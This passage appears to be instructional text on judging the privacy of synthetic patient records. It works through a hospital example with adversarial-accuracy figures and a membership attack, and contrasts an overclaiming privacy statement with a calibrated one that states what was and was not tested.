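Suppose the hospital randomly splits 10,000 patients into two equal halves, trains a generator on one half without differential privacy and produces 5,000 synthetic records. Train AA is 0.541 and Test AA is 0.545, so the gap is 0.004. At this sample size, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.007. If the synthetic data contained near-copies of 140 training records (2.8%), the expected gap would be only two standard deviations. The hospital also runs a membership attack, which flags 5.3% of the training records and 5.0% of the held-out ones.

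The evidence does not support this statement:

> Our synthetic data passed its privacy test with a score of 0.004, well below the accepted limit of 0.03. The data is anonymous, and nobody can use it to find out whether a patient was in the original records.

Nobody has established 0.03 as a safe limit, and the last sentence rules out attacks that the hospital never tried. The next statement describes the attacker, the evidence and the risks that remain:

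> We compared our synthetic records with 5,000 patient records that we used for training and 5,000 that we held out. The synthetic records were not detectably closer to the training records (Train AA 0.541, Test AA 0.545, permutation test p = 0.29). This test could easily have missed near-copies of up to about 140 patients' records, and more if the generator copied only parts of records. We also simulated an attacker who has a patient's full record and this synthetic file, but no access to the generator. The attack flagged 5.3% of the training records and 5.0% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. We have not tested stronger attacks or measured the risk to individual patients with unusual records. We did not use differential privacy, so we cannot give an upper limit on the risk.
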